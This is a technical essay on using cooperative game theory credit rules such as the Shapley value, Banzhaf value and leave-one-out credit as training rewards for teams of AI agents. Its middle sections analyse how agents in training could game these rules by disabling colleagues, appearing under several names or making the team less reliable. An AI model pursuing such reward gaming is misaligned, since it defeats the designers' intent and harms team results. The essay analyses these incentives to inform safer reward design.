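# Credit-assignment axioms from cooperative game theory as training rewards for teams of AI agents

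## How cooperative game theory divides a team's result, and what changes when the shares are training rewards

Cooperative game theory studies how the members of a group can divide what they produce together. Its best-known division rule is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (Basteck and Huettner, 2023) lists cost sharing, crediting online advertisements with sales, and interpreting machine-learning models among the uses of such rules.

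Researchers have recently applied the same rules to teams of AI agents. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a team in which one language model plans a data analysis, a second queries the database and a third interprets the results. An evaluator scores the final answer. A trainer may want to improve the three models by reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward, but there is only one score for all three. Splitting that score among them is the credit-assignment problem.

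Cooperative game theory is attractive partly because its rules come with justifications. Each rule satisfies a short list of axioms about fair division, and in the best cases it is the only rule that does. Some trainers now cite those axioms as reasons to expect good behaviour. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026), a method that divides a reward among several candidate answers, defends the axiom that useless contributors get nothing on the ground that it prevents free-riding. It may do so, but the axiom is a statement about fair shares, and a further argument is needed to predict from it what agents will learn to do.

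### The coalition game

A coalition game consists of a finite set N of n players and a function v that assigns a worth v(S) to every subset S of N, called a coalition. The empty coalition has a worth of zero. The game includes no other information about the players, so two teams that work in completely different ways are the same game if every coalition in one is worth the same as its counterpart in the other.

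Suppose a team has one checker and two workers, and its task is worth 1 if finished. Finishing requires the checker and at least one worker, so any coalition that includes both is worth 1. Every other coalition is worth 0, including the two workers without the checker. Game theorists call this the glove market, in which two people each hold a left glove, one holds a right glove, and only a matching pair has value. Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through the glove version in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning.

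The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the amount by which the coalition's worth rises when i joins. A worker who joins the checker alone contributes 1. A worker who joins the checker and the other worker contributes 0, because those two could already complete the task. The two workers are therefore substitutes, meaning that each adds less when the other is present, while the checker and a worker are complements, meaning that each adds more when the other is present.

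### The axioms

A credit rule φ takes the whole function v and returns a number φᵢ(v) for each player i. This literature relies mainly on five axioms.

- Efficiency: the sum of φᵢ(v) over all players i equals v(N).
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
- Null player: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- Additivity: φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) for any two games v and w on the same players.
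- Strong monotonicity: if v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S) for every S without i, then φᵢ(v) ≥ φᵢ(w).

Efficiency here means that the credits add up to what the team earned. Symmetry requires the rule to give the two workers equal credit. A fourth agent that only watched would be a null player and would get zero. Additivity lets a team that does two separate tasks work out the credit for each and add the results. Under strong monotonicity, a player that contributes at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another must get at least as much credit in the first game.

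Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies the first four. Lists of his axioms differ from one text to the next. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Shapley value* gives his original three, where one axiom covers both efficiency and null player by requiring any group that contains every player who affects the result to divide its whole worth among its own members. Basteck and Huettner remark that additivity is a desirable technical property but has a weaker claim to fairness than the other axioms. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) replaces additivity with strong monotonicity and shows that the Shapley value is the only symmetric and efficient rule that satisfies it. This theorem is more interesting for the study of incentives, since strong monotonicity seems to guarantee that contributing more never hurts.

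### The rules on one example

To find the Shapley value, picture the players arriving one at a time, each collecting its marginal contribution to those already present, and average over all n! orders of arrival. In a formula,

φᵢ(v) = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Three players can arrive in six orders. In four of them, at least one worker arrives before the checker, so the checker completes the team and gets the 1. In the other two, the checker arrives first and the worker who arrives second gets the 1. The checker's credit is therefore 4/6 = 2/3, and each worker's is 1/6.

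The raw Banzhaf value drops the story about arrival and gives every coalition the same weight:

βᵢ(v) = [ 1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹ ] × Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The checker could join four coalitions of the others, and three of them contain a worker, so its credit is 3/4. Each worker could also join four coalitions but adds value only when it joins the checker alone, so its credit is 1/4. The three credits add up to 5/4, which is more than the task is worth. The normalised Banzhaf value corrects the total by multiplying each credit by v(N) and dividing by the sum of the raw credits. This gives the checker 3/5 and each worker 1/5.

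Leave-one-out credit uses only an agent's marginal contribution to the rest of the team, v(N) − v(N∖{i}). Multi-agent learning researchers call it a difference reward. The checker gets 1 because the team fails without it, and each worker gets 0 because the team still succeeds with the other worker. These credits add up to 1 only by coincidence. If the team had only one worker, the checker and the worker would each get 1, for a total of twice what the task is worth.

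All these formulas except the normalised one are semivalues, which are weighted averages of marginal contributions whose weights depend only on the size of the coalition. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026), or *First-Order Efficiency* for short, explains how the axioms lead to this family. Any fixed weighted average of marginal contributions satisfies additivity and gives null players zero. Adding symmetry makes the weights depend only on coalition size. Semivalues need not satisfy efficiency, and the Shapley value is the only one that does.

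Leave-one-out credit is appealing largely because it requires little computation. It needs the worth of the full team and one further evaluation per agent, while the exact Shapley value needs the worth of every coalition, more than a million for twenty agents. Garrido-Merchán shows that the leave-one-out difference is one term of the Shapley sum, with weight 1/n. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains teams of language models using that one difference and presents it as an approximation to the Shapley value. For the workers in the example, this approximation gives 0, while the Shapley value is 1/6.

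The core instead requires that no coalition be able to do better alone. It contains every division x of v(N) in which the members of each coalition S together receive at least v(S). In the example, the checker and the first worker can earn 1 together, so they must receive at least 1, which leaves nothing for the second worker. By the same argument, the checker and the second worker must receive at least 1, which leaves nothing for the first. The core therefore contains exactly one division, with 1 for the checker and 0 for each worker. Other games have many core divisions or none. If any two of three agents can do the job, for example, the core is empty because no division can give every pair the whole result.

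The nucleolus always selects a single division. A coalition's dissatisfaction is its worth minus what its members receive. The nucleolus makes the largest dissatisfaction as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. When the core contains any divisions, the nucleolus is one of them, so in this example it is again 1, 0, 0.

| Rule | Checker | Worker | Worker | Sum | Axioms it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
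| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 | none of the five |
| Raw Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 | efficiency |
| Normalised Banzhaf value | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 | additivity, strong monotonicity |
| Leave-one-out credit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | efficiency |
| Nucleolus | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | additivity, strong monotonicity |

The normalised Banzhaf value and the nucleolus are both efficient and symmetric, and both give null players zero. They differ from the Shapley value, which is the only rule that combines these properties with additivity or strong monotonicity according to the uniqueness theorems, so neither rule can be additive or strongly monotone.

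Garrido-Merchán comments on the glove market that the Shapley value measures what each agent contributes on average, while the core measures what each could insist on. Either seems a defensible way for an outside judge to describe a finished piece of work.

When the shares are used as training rewards, the choice of rule affects what an agent can learn. A worker that does its job well earns 1/6 under one rule and nothing under the other, and an agent cannot learn from a reward that is zero whatever it does.

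### From judging a division to paying for behaviour

Shapley was trying to measure what a game is worth to a player, not to design incentives. Roth (2005), in *Introduction to the Shapley Value*, describes the 1953 paper as a proposal to put a number on the value of playing a game, and Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, defines the result as "an a priori evaluation of the prospects of a player". On that reading, the game exists before anyone evaluates it, and the evaluation does not change it.

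A trainer has to construct the game before dividing the team's result. Garrido-Merchán interprets v(C), the worth of a coalition C, as the return the team obtains when the agents outside C follow some default policy. For language models, Yang and colleagues replay the original run up to the first turn of a removed agent. From then on, the remaining agents write new messages, and the removed agents produce only a baseline output, such as doing nothing. The coalition's worth is the evaluator's score for the new final answer. Each agent's Shapley value then becomes its reward. Training on these rewards changes the agents, and the changed agents generate a new game in the next round, so after many rounds the game depends partly on the rule used to divide the result.

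All of this can happen without any agent intending to cheat. Reinforcement learning relies on small variations in an agent's behavior from run to run, and makes the variants that receive more reward more common. If some variants happen to leave a colleague less useful and also receive more reward, they will spread. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar observation about redundancy. Duplicate resources can distort the division whether they come from a malicious player or simply from abundant data.

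Economists have a standard two-stage way to model players who shape the game before anyone divides the proceeds. In *Biform Games* (Brandenburger and Stuart, 2004), each player i first chooses a strategy sᵢ, and the strategies together determine a coalition game V(s₁, …, sₙ). A rule for dividing the proceeds of that game then fixes the payoffs, which the players anticipate when they choose their strategies. *Biform Games* uses the core to divide the proceeds. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) had already used the same structure with the Shapley value in the second stage. Training pushes agents towards strategies that earn higher rewards, even if the agents don't look ahead as these players do.

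The axiomatic tradition does consider changes to the game. Strong monotonicity, for example, is a comparison between games. Basteck and Huettner study manipulation directly, defining it as modifying a game to raise a coalition's total payoff without creating additional surplus. They prove that, except with two players, the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that gives null players zero and also blocks two kinds of manipulation. Under this rule, a coalition cannot gain by lowering its own worth while everything else stays the same, or by shifting worth among its own subgroups while outsiders' contributions stay the same.

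The protection depends on the condition about outsiders. In Basteck and Huettner's example, search, display and email advertisements share the credit for winning customers. The managers of search and email reattribute 12 points of their joint success to email alone, in a way that lowers what display adds to email by 12. That contribution has weight 1/6 in display's Shapley value, so display loses 2 points to search and email, although the three services together win as many customers as before.

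### What an agent can change

An agent in training can change the game by changing its own effort, what the other agents can achieve without it, or which agents the trainer counts as players.

Rewarding effort is often harmless, but an agent can also earn credit for effort that doesn't improve the team's result. Suppose the second worker starts out idle, which makes it a null player. The Shapley value then gives the checker and the first worker 1/2 each. If the second worker learns to do the job, the credits become 2/3 for the checker and 1/6 for each worker. The second worker has gained 1/6 although the team's result is still 1, and the first worker has lost 1/3 without doing anything differently. Leave-one-out credit would have given the second worker nothing.

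Sharing a result can also lead to too little effort. Hart and Moore imagine a chef who could learn a cuisine at a cost of 100, which would be worth 240 to a tycoon on a yacht. If a third person, the skipper, owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both to benefit from the skill. The three would split the 240 equally, and the chef's share of 80 would not cover the cost, so the chef does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef needs only the tycoon's agreement, receives 120 and learns it. A trainer who penalizes agents for the computation they use could face the same problem.

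It is more worrying that an agent can raise its own reward by changing what the others can achieve. When both workers can do the job, each has a Shapley value of 1/6. If the first worker makes the second useless, the game reduces to the checker and one worker, and the first worker's value rises to 1/2. The team still finishes the task. Conversely, a worker who teaches a colleague the job falls from 1/2 to 1/6, losing two thirds of its reward.

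Yang and colleagues argue that the Shapley value rewards neither duplication nor sabotage, because duplicated work has a marginal contribution near zero and sabotage shrinks the total to be divided. Neither claim holds in general. In the checker-and-workers game, the duplicate worker receives 1/6, and disabling it leaves the total at 1. Sabotage that does shrink the total can still benefit the saboteur. In an example by Brandenburger and Stuart, three firms sell identical products to two buyers, and competition leaves the firms with nothing. One firm then runs negative advertising that lowers what buyers will pay for its rivals' products. The total value falls from 4 to 3, but the value the others could create without the advertiser falls from 4 to 2, and the advertiser's share rises from 0 to 1.

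How much an agent can gain by sabotaging its colleagues depends on how the trainer measures the coalitions. Yang and colleagues propose replaying the run without the agent, which also removes what it did to its colleagues during the run. Sabotage within a single run therefore would not make those colleagues look worse without it. Damage that outlasts the run would still make them look worse, for instance if one worker takes all the practice and the other never learns. A method that needs less compute deletes the agent's part from a finished run and keeps the others' recorded outputs, so even short-lived damage would affect the comparison.

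The axioms help least with the number of players, because each takes N as fixed. If the trainer counts the two workers as one player, the Shapley value gives that player 1/2, but counted separately, they get 1/3 between them. Under a rule that splits the result equally, a worker that appears under two names raises its share from 1/3 to 1/2. Under the other rules, whether extra names raise a worker's share depends on the game. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley axioms to train teams whose membership varies, but a random draw picks the team. An orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and starts other agents to do the parts, can choose the number of players itself.

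### When a reward is safe

Here, a reward is safe if an agent can increase it only through changes the designer wants. If an agent controls several identities, this applies to their total reward. The definition should depend on what the designer wants, because whether a change is desirable can't be derived from the axioms. For example, a second worker who can take over if the first one fails may be a useful backup or a waste of computation.

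Garrido-Merchán proves a proposition that shows what safety requires in the simplest case, where the designer wants only a better team result. When the agents take the joint action a, the team's return is u(a) and agent i receives the reward u(a) − u(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ), where cᵢ is a fixed default action and a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions. As long as the others' actions stay fixed, the subtracted term, or baseline, does not depend on what agent i does, so any change in the agent's reward equals the change in the team's return. Giving every agent the full return would have the same property, but Garrido-Merchán points out that subtracting the baseline changes the variance of the learning signal without changing the equilibria.

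The proof requires that an agent cannot change the baseline. Brandenburger and Stuart call the corresponding condition No Externalities: a player's choice of strategy does not affect the value the remaining players can create without it. If this condition holds and the set of players is fixed, an agent can raise its leave-one-out credit only by improving the team's result. Without the condition, an agent can raise its credit by lowering the baseline, as the advertiser did. The Shapley value also rewards contributions to coalitions smaller than the full team, so even under No Externalities an agent can raise its share without improving the result, as the idle worker did when it gained 1/6.

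Equal division passes some tests that the Shapley value fails. With the set of players fixed, each agent's reward rises exactly when the team's result does. Basteck and Huettner prove that, again except with two players, equal division is the only efficient and symmetric rule under which no coalition can gain from any internal reallocation, including those that change what outsiders contribute. But an agent that does nothing gets the same share as the checker, and agents have a reason to appear under several names.

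Safety also does not guarantee the best total surplus, the largest result the team could reach after costs. Brandenburger and Stuart describe three players who each choose between an old technology and a new one that pays off only if at least two adopt it. Each player receives its leave-one-out credit, and no player can affect what the other two would achieve without that player. If all three use the old technology, the total is 6 and each receives 2. A player who switches alone lowers the total to 5 and its own credit to 1, so nobody switches, even though the total would be 9 and each would receive 3 if all three switched.

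## Efficiency: should the credits add up to the team's result?

Leave-one-out credit gives each agent the right incentive in the simplest case, although the credits need not add up to what the team earned. Shapley credits always add up, but an idle worker could gain by duplicating a colleague. Efficiency itself may therefore damage incentives. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, gave the classic argument that it does in teams where only the total output can be observed. Economists call a division balanced if it satisfies the efficiency axiom, and Holmstrom argued that balanced shares give every agent too little reason to work.

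### Shares of a total

Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) sets out the model and fills gaps in the original proof. Each of two or more agents chooses an effort aᵢ, which costs it cᵢ(aᵢ). The team's output x rises with each agent's effort, and the total surplus is the output minus all the costs. Since only x is observable, agent i's pay, sᵢ(x), can depend only on x. Balance requires these payments to add up to x for every x.

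The theorem concerns pure Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. It states that no balanced sharing rule makes the efforts with the best total surplus an equilibrium. A short proof compares two conditions. For the best total surplus, an extra unit of effort must add as much to output as it costs:

∂x/∂aᵢ = cᵢ′(aᵢ).

An agent that maximises its own pay minus its own cost instead chooses

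sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = cᵢ′(aᵢ).

Both conditions hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, so that each agent receives the whole marginal return on its effort. But if the shares always add up to x, their slopes add up to 1, so they cannot all equal 1 in a team of two or more agents.

Border labels this a "Fake Proof" because it covers only smooth sharing rules, and a rule with sudden jumps might do better. The full proof covers those rules too. Suppose any one agent could lower output by a small amount ε by shirking. Starting from the best efforts, this would save the agent about ε in costs. An observer who sees only the total can't tell who shirked, so the rule has to deter everyone by cutting every agent's pay by about ε. With n agents, total pay must therefore fall by about nε, but under a balanced rule it falls by only ε.

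Suppose two agents choose efforts a₁ and a₂, which produce an output of a₁ + a₂ and cost each agent aᵢ²/2. The surplus, output minus total costs, is largest when each agent's effort is 1, which gives an output of 2, total costs of 1 and a surplus of 1. Under equal shares, each agent keeps half of what it adds, so it chooses an effort of 1/2. Output drops to 1, costs drop to 1/8 each, and the surplus drops to 0.75. No other percentage split gives a larger surplus. The loss grows with the size of the team. Ten such agents with equal shares produce a total of 1 instead of 10, for a surplus of 0.95 out of a possible 5.

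Giving up balance solves the problem. Border describes a scheme that pays each agent a fixed sum if output reaches the best level and nothing otherwise. In the two-agent example, the sum could be 0.9. An agent that shirks saves at most 0.5 and loses 0.9, so both agents work if each expects the other to. Both staying idle is also an equilibrium, because neither could profitably reach the target alone. The agents receive 1.8 of the 2 they produce, or nothing if they fall short, so someone outside the team has to keep the rest. Holmstrom saw this as a reason for firms to have owners who do not work in them. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* adds that shareholders are useful in this role even if they don't monitor.

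A trainer has more freedom than a shareholder because nobody has to finance the rewards used in training. The trainer can give every agent the team's full output as its reward. Each agent's reward then rises by one unit for every unit of team output (a slope of 1), and the rewards of all n agents add up to n times that output.

### Shares that use coalition worths

The theorem assumes that pay depends only on the team's total output. VoxEU notes that a firm that knew exactly who did what could pay each worker enough to make the optimal effort. A trainer who measures the worth of each coalition has some of that knowledge, and Shapley credit uses it.

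In the two-agent example, an agent working alone produces output equal to its effort, so v(1) = a₁, v(2) = a₂ and v(12) = a₁ + a₂. Each agent's Shapley value is therefore its own effort. The credits add up to the output, yet each agent receives the whole return on its work, so each chooses an effort of 1 and the team reaches the best total surplus.

This works because the agents' outputs simply add. For any two-agent game, averaging over the two orders of arrival gives agent 1 a credit of

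φ₁ = ½ [ v(1) + v(12) − v(2) ].

Suppose agent 1 works harder and this does not change v(2), what agent 2 could achieve alone. Agent 1's credit under the Shapley value then rises by the average of the increases in v(1) and v(12). This equals the team's gain, the increase in v(12), only if the extra effort adds as much when agent 1 works alone as it does in the team. When the agents are complements, the effort adds less alone, so agent 1 gets too little credit for it. When they are substitutes, it adds more alone, so agent 1 gets too much.

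If a task worth 10 requires both agents, each agent's Shapley value is 5 when both work. Suppose working reduces the first agent's payoff by 6 and the second's by 2. The first agent would lose 1 overall by working, so it shirks, and the team forgoes a surplus of 2. A split of 7 and 3 also adds up to 10 and would leave both agents better off working. Holmstrom's theorem does not rule out this split because effort here is all or nothing. But the trainer would have to know how much working reduces each agent's payoff, and the symmetry axiom forbids the unequal split.

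Now suppose that either agent can do the task alone, at a cost of 3. If both work, each has a Shapley value of 5 and keeps 2 after costs. An agent that stopped would become a null player and get nothing, so both keep working. The surplus is 4, but it would be 7 if only one worked. The second agent's work costs 3 and adds only a backup, which the task as described does not need.

### One deviation at a time

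Leave-one-out credit works correctly in both tasks. When both agents are necessary, each receives 10, enough to cover its cost of 6 or 2. When either agent is enough and both work, each receives 0, so one stops. The other then receives 10 and keeps working.

The reason is the same as without costs, provided that agent i can't change the baseline v(N∖{i}) or the other agents' costs. Any change agent i makes alone then changes its reward after costs and the total surplus by exactly the same amount.

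Game theorists call this an exact potential game. Whenever one agent alone changes its action, a single function, the potential, changes by the same amount as that agent's payoff. Here the potential is the total surplus. Garrido-Merchán explains that such games suit agents that learn independently because every improving step raises the potential, so in a finite game the steps cannot cycle and must end at a pure equilibrium. The combination of actions with the highest surplus is always one of the equilibria.

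The agents may settle at another equilibrium. Suppose again that the task is worth 10 and requires both agents, but now each has a cost of 6. If both work, each receives a reward of 10 and nets 4, so neither wants to stop, even though their combined cost of 12 exceeds the task's value. If one stopped alone, the team would lose more, because the other would still incur its cost of 6 and the team would produce nothing. The loss ends only if both stop together, but a reward based on single deviations gives neither a reason to stop first.

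Balanced credit prevents this failure. If an agent can always stay idle at no cost and for no credit, in equilibrium it works only if its credit covers its cost. So when the credits add up to the team's worth, that worth covers the total cost. In the example, the Shapley value would give each agent 5 for work that costs 6, so neither works.

Garrido-Merchán finds the leave-one-out formula in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, an auction design that charges each bidder for the loss its presence causes the others. The mechanism makes honest bidding the best policy and selects the allocation with the highest total surplus, but its payments do not balance, just as leave-one-out credits do not necessarily add up to the team's result.

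### When no team is stable

Some systems have a fixed amount to pay out. In *Compensation Design*, Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026) study a platform with a budget B and contributors who each decide whether to take part, at a cost the platform doesn't know. The worth of the participating group has diminishing returns, meaning a contributor adds no more to a group after others join it than before, so contributors are never complements. One example in the paper is Index, a scheme from the startup Parallel that pays publishers based on their estimated Shapley values when AI agents use their work.

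A natural rule pays each participant the budget B times its Shapley value divided by the group's worth, so the payments always add up to the budget. Anagnostides and colleagues construct a four-agent game that has no pure Nash equilibrium under this rule. In one version, scaled here to give mostly whole numbers, the budget is 60 and the four agents have costs of 15, 10, 12 and 20. Agent 3 always wants to take part, but the others can join and leave in the following cycle, where the last step leads back to the first team.

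| Team | Worth | Next move | Mover's pay if in the team | Mover's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 68 | Agent 2 joins | 10.4 | 10 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 78 | Agent 1 leaves | 14.6 | 15 |
| 2, 3 | 60 | Agent 4 joins | 20.5 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 60 | Agent 2 leaves | 9.5 | 10 |
| 3, 4 | 58 | Agent 1 joins | 15.4 | 15 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 78 | Agent 4 leaves | 19.6 | 20 |

The rescaling causes much of the problem. When agent 2 joins the first team, agent 1's Shapley value falls only from 20 to 19, but its reward falls from 17.6 to 14.6 because the same budget is now spread over a larger total worth. Agent 4 then joins a team to which it adds nothing.

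Paying for marginal contributions instead removes the cycle. Each participant receives B × [v(S) − v(S∖{i})] / v(S), which is leave-one-out credit rescaled by the same factor. With diminishing returns, these payments never exceed the budget, but they may leave some of it unspent. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium exists if every cost is below the budget. Joining is profitable exactly when (1 − cᵢ/B) × v(S ∪ {i}) > v(S), so every profitable move raises the product of the group's worth and its members' factors (1 − cᵢ/B). In the four-agent game, agents 1 and 3 form a stable team worth 68, while the best team the budget could cover is worth 78.

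The worst-case loss is moderate. If λ is the largest individual cost as a fraction of the budget, the best affordable worth is at most (2 − λ)/(1 − λ) times the worth in any pure equilibrium. This factor is 2.11 for λ = 0.1 and approaches 2 as λ shrinks. No deterministic rule that ignores costs and always has an equilibrium can guarantee a factor below 2. Suppose the budget is 100 and eighteen contributors are identical except for their costs, with nine having no costs and nine having costs of 10.5 each. The nine without costs take part. Under any rule that treats equals equally, a tenth contributor would receive at most 10, so the nine with costs stay out. The platform gets nine contributions, although its budget could have covered the costs of all eighteen.

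These results seem to conflict with older ones in which the Shapley value guarantees equilibria. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) studies agents that choose which jobs to work on and share the worth of each job with the others who chose it. A sharing rule guarantees a pure equilibrium in every such game only if it is equivalent to a generalised weighted Shapley value, which can give agents different weights and priorities. If the credits must also add up to the worth of each job, the rule has to apply this value to the jobs' actual worth. Otherwise, it may apply the value to some other function.

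Leave-one-out credit also belongs to this family. Any game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, each of which produces value only if all of a given set of players are present. In a unanimity game with k necessary players, the Shapley value gives each of them 1/k of the value produced, while leave-one-out credit gives each of them all of it. Leave-one-out credit is therefore the Shapley value of a different game, in which the weight of each unanimity game is multiplied by its number of necessary players.

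The conflict is only apparent, because dividing the credits by the group's worth takes them outside the family. Ordinary Shapley credit still has a potential after each agent subtracts a cost that depends only on its own participation. So a trainer risks the cycle by rescaling every team's credits to the same fixed total, but not by using unmodified Shapley values.

Even with a fixed budget, the missing equilibrium may be less of a problem for learning agents. Anagnostides and colleagues also consider agents that use no-regret learning, a family of methods whose average reward eventually matches that of the best fixed action. For λ below 1/2, the best worth achievable within the budget is at most 2/(1 − 2λ) times the average worth during such learning, or 2.5 times for λ = 0.1, under both marginal-contribution and Shapley payments. But the bound applies to an average over time, and a trainer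 usually keeps the last version of the agents. In the four-agent cycle, that could be a team worth 58 or one worth 78.

Even when an equilibrium is guaranteed to exist, training may not find it soon. Under marginal-contribution payments, the sequence of profitable moves can be exponentially long in the number of agents.

### The total as a safeguard

Leave-one-out credit has the better record so far, but it has a serious safety problem because it rewards single points of failure and gives no credit for full redundancy. If three agents are all indispensable to a task worth 1, each receives 1, for a total of 3. If each agent could do the task alone, all three receive 0.

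Leave-one-out credits can reward a team for becoming less reliable. Suppose each of the three agents independently breaks down 10% of the time. If any one agent can do the task alone, the team succeeds in 99.9% of cases, and the credits are 0.009 each, or 0.027 in total. If the agents reorganise so that all three are needed, the team succeeds in only 72.9% of cases, but the credits rise to 0.729 each, or 2.187 in total, which is 81 times as much. Under the Shapley value or any other balanced rule, the total would fall from 0.999 to 0.729.

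The main argument for efficiency as a safety property is that, with a fixed set of players, the credits always add up to the team's worth v(N), so the team cannot raise its total reward without raising v(N). This argument is especially strong when one learner effectively collects all the credits, for instance when a single model plays every role and the trainer maximises the sum of the rewards. With leave-one-out credit, that model could gain by giving each of its roles a separate piece of essential information. A trainer who uses leave-one-out credit and wants backups would have to reward them separately.

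Balance also matters when a trainer needs the credits to break the team's result into parts. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a team whose three members would produce 4, 4 and 1 alone. Each pair produces 3 more than the sum of its members' solo results, and the full team produces 14. The leave-one-out credits are 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15 because they count some benefits of cooperation more than once. A system that learns to predict the team's result by adding up these credits would overestimate it by 1.

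The protection covers only the total, so some agents can still gain at the expense of others, as in Basteck and Huettner's advertising example. One agent can also take a larger share of the fixed total by entering clones of itself. A balanced rule that gives null players zero cannot also satisfy collusion neutrality, the axiom that two players' combined credit stays the same when they act as one. Since v(N) is usually an evaluator's score, balance also does not stop agents from deceiving the evaluator.

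### Training without private costs

Holmstrom's agents shirk because effort lowers their own utility. An AI agent in training often has no such penalty. Without one, equal division gives credits that add up to the team's result and aligns each agent's incentives with the team's, so the theorem is no reason to avoid it.

The training objective can reintroduce private costs, for example if the trainer penalizes each agent for computation. Training from human feedback also often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which Garrido-Merchán compares to a limit on how far the trained model may travel. If each of ten agents has its own penalty but receives only a tenth of the team's result, it has a tenth of the incentive to move, and the logic of the theorem applies again. The same remedy works, because the trainer can multiply all the rewards by ten, or divide the penalties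 by ten, and nobody has to pay for the difference.

Shapley credit can misdirect agents even when they have no private costs, because working on one job prevents an agent from working on another. Suppose ten identical agents choose between one large job worth 10, which a single agent can do as well as ten, and small jobs worth 1 each. The best arrangement puts one agent on the large job and nine on small ones, for a total of 19. Under the Shapley value, the agents on the large job split the 10 equally. If eight agents are already on it, a ninth would receive 10/9 for joining, more than the 1 it earns from a small job. In equilibrium at least nine agents work on the large job, and the team earns 10 or 11. Under leave-one-out credit, two agents on the large job would each receive 0 for it, so all but one switch to small jobs, and the team earns 19.

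Augustine, Chen and colleagues (2010) prove in *Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games* that examples like this are close to the worst case. In their model, agents choose among teams with diminishing returns and have no private costs. Both Shapley credit and leave-one-out credit give an exact potential game, and even the worst equilibrium reaches at least half of the best total. Under leave-one-out credit, some equilibrium always reaches the best total, while under Shapley credit even the best equilibrium can fall short by a factor close to 2 when there are many agents. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report that giving the agents unequal weights does not remove this shortfall.

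Under a third rule in Augustine and colleagues, each agent permanently keeps credit for at least what it added to its team when it joined, given who was already there. The credits always add up to the team's worth and the best total is always an equilibrium, so balance alone does not cause the problem. If the ten agents start out unassigned and choose one after another, the first takes the large job and receives 10. The second would add nothing there, so it takes a small job, as do the rest, and the team earns 19. The ten agents are identical, but the first earns ten times as much as each of the others because it chose first.

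## Symmetry: equal credit for equal contributions

The symmetry axiom requires that two agents receive equal credit if they add the same amount to every coalition. The rule that gave the first of ten identical agents all the credit for the large job breaks this axiom.

### Equal treatment, anonymity and equal division

Symmetry, also known as equal treatment, is easy to confuse with anonymity and equal division. An anonymous rule ignores agents' names, so two agents who trade places in the game also trade credits. Equal division gives every agent the same credit regardless of contribution.

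Agents A, B and C play the checker-and-workers game, with either A or B as the checker. An artificial rule that favours A shows how symmetry and anonymity differ. It assigns Shapley values if A's is higher than everyone else's, and divides credit equally otherwise. The last rule in the table credits each agent with its marginal contribution when the agents join in the fixed order A, B, C.

| Rule | Credits of A, B, C when A checks | Credits of A, B, C when B checks | Symmetric? | Anonymous? |
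|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | yes | yes |
| Shapley value | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | yes | yes |
| Rule that favours A | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | yes | no |
| Fixed order | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | no | no |

The rule that favours A always gives interchangeable agents equal credit, but it gives A 2/3 for checking and B only 1/3 for the same work. Anonymity rules out this difference. It also implies symmetry, because swapping two interchangeable agents leaves the game unchanged, so their credits must be equal. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives this argument and warns that many authors use "symmetry" to mean anonymity.

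Symmetry alone barely constrains how much each agent gets. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) note in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games* that the Shapley value and equal division both satisfy it, although equal division pays even idle agents. In *Equal-Pay Contracts*, Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (2026) study an employer who pays a team of n agents for a successful project. They show that paying all hired agents the same can divide the employer's profit by a factor that grows like log n / log log n, even if the agents' contributions are additive. Symmetry does not require this loss, because it allows unequal pay for unequal contributions.

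### What symmetry does for training

Suppose one language model plays both workers, and a rule gives a reward of 1 to the worker listed first and 0 to the other. If the prompt mentions the position, the model learns to work when it is listed first but gets no reward for working otherwise. If the prompt does not mention it, the same behaviour receives 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The average reward is the same as under an even split, but the training signal is noisier. Symmetric credit avoids both problems, which matters most when several agents share parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

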